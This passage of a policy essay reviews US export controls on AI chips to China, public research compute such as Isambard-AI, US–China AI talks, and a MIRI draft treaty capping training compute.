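Beijing also discouraged companies from buying the chips that Washington was willing to sell. Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later the internet regulator told companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, Phenomenal World reports. In December 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, acknowledged that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese companies clearly still wanted Nvidia's chips, since hundreds of thousands of them were smuggled, but the government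 preferred a shortage to dependence on a supplier that had already cut China off once.

### How much went to safety and public access?

None of the eight American changes was mainly meant to prevent accidents or loss of control, and the diffusion rule, which came closest, never took full effect. The laws that do use compute for safety, by setting thresholds for large training runs, came from the European Union, California and New York. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its reporting rules, within hours of taking office.

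Governments have also built computers for researchers, though on a much smaller scale than the companies. In January 2023, the American task force on a National AI Research Resource asked for $2.6 billion over six years. A year later the government opened a pilot instead, mostly with existing federal machines and computing that companies donated. Britain did more, using its own money. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, or about one Isambard-AI every two hours.

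India subsidized rentals. By late 2025 its government had arranged for private providers to offer about 38,000 AI chips to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour. The European Union plans "gigafactories" of around 100,000 chips each, large enough to train frontier models.

The safety researchers had worried that public compute would let more people carry out dangerous training runs. That worry seems premature at Isambard-AI's scale. If the whole machine worked on one model at 35 percent of its peak speed, it would take about two months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 20 months to reach 10²⁶. It is much better suited to studying and adapting existing models, as Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane recommended in 2022.

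### Overuse, and its opposite

In 2021 Anderljung feared that American policymakers would overuse their control of the chip supply, and until early 2025 events closely matched his warning. Washington first denied chips to particular buyers, then denied the best chips to all of China, then rationed them for much of the world. Chinese companies bought more domestic chips, which no foreign government can count.

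He was less right about how hard it would be for Washington to hold back. Once Trump wanted minerals, revenue and good relations with Xi, he loosened the controls despite objections from both parties. The strategists had imagined officials too hawkish to offer China credible assurances. Under Trump, the assurances also lacked credibility because the policy kept changing. A Chinese company that planned its data centers around the H20 in early 2025 would have lost its supply in April, regained it in July, and then heard from its own government that it should not buy the chip.

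The reversals also weakened the case for denial, because denial takes years to work. Selling the H200 for even one year could have undone much of its effect. Beijing limited the damage by refusing the chips, so American policy deserves little credit for the outcome.

### Talks without inspectors

People who think the controls harmed cooperation can point to the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, where the American delegation wanted to discuss risks and the Chinese delegation protested American restrictions on China's AI industry. The controls also made it harder to persuade China to accept verification. Chinese regulators treated the idea of a chip that reports its location as a security threat, and they had reason to be suspicious because the country proposing it was also trying to hold China back. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defense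 bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The opposing case is that China would have had little reason to bargain if Washington had held nothing it wanted. The October 2025 truce is good evidence that export controls can win concessions. The controls also did not prevent later talks. In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, although no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

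The controls probably did give Washington something to negotiate with, but Washington used it to get magnets, lower trade barriers and a share of Nvidia's revenue. Nobody has produced evidence that it offered chips in exchange for a safety commitment. The controls also don't explain the new dialogue very well, because by 2026 AI agents were breaking into real computer systems, which gave both governments a reason to talk regardless of the chip trade. The harm the controls did to relations is also hard to measure, because tariffs and Taiwan would have strained them anyway.

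None of these talks has produced a limit on training compute or a right to inspect the other side's chips. Outside government, people have written detailed proposals for both. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wanted to forbid anyone from holding more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That November, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley nonprofit that Soares runs, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would:

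- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations,
- monitor those above 10²²,
- require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility.

These limits are far stricter than any existing law. At 35 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about three weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and nearly six years to reach the threshold for the ban. The ban would have applied to DeepSeek's V3, but not to Microsoft's Phi-4, which outscored GPT-4. Scher and colleagues anticipated that developers could train capable models with less compute, so their treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods.

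Such a ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because inspectors would have to find out what researchers were working on. That difficulty had led the strategists to target compute rather than ideas. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would work if governments adopted it at once, but conceded that governments did not yet have the political will to do so.
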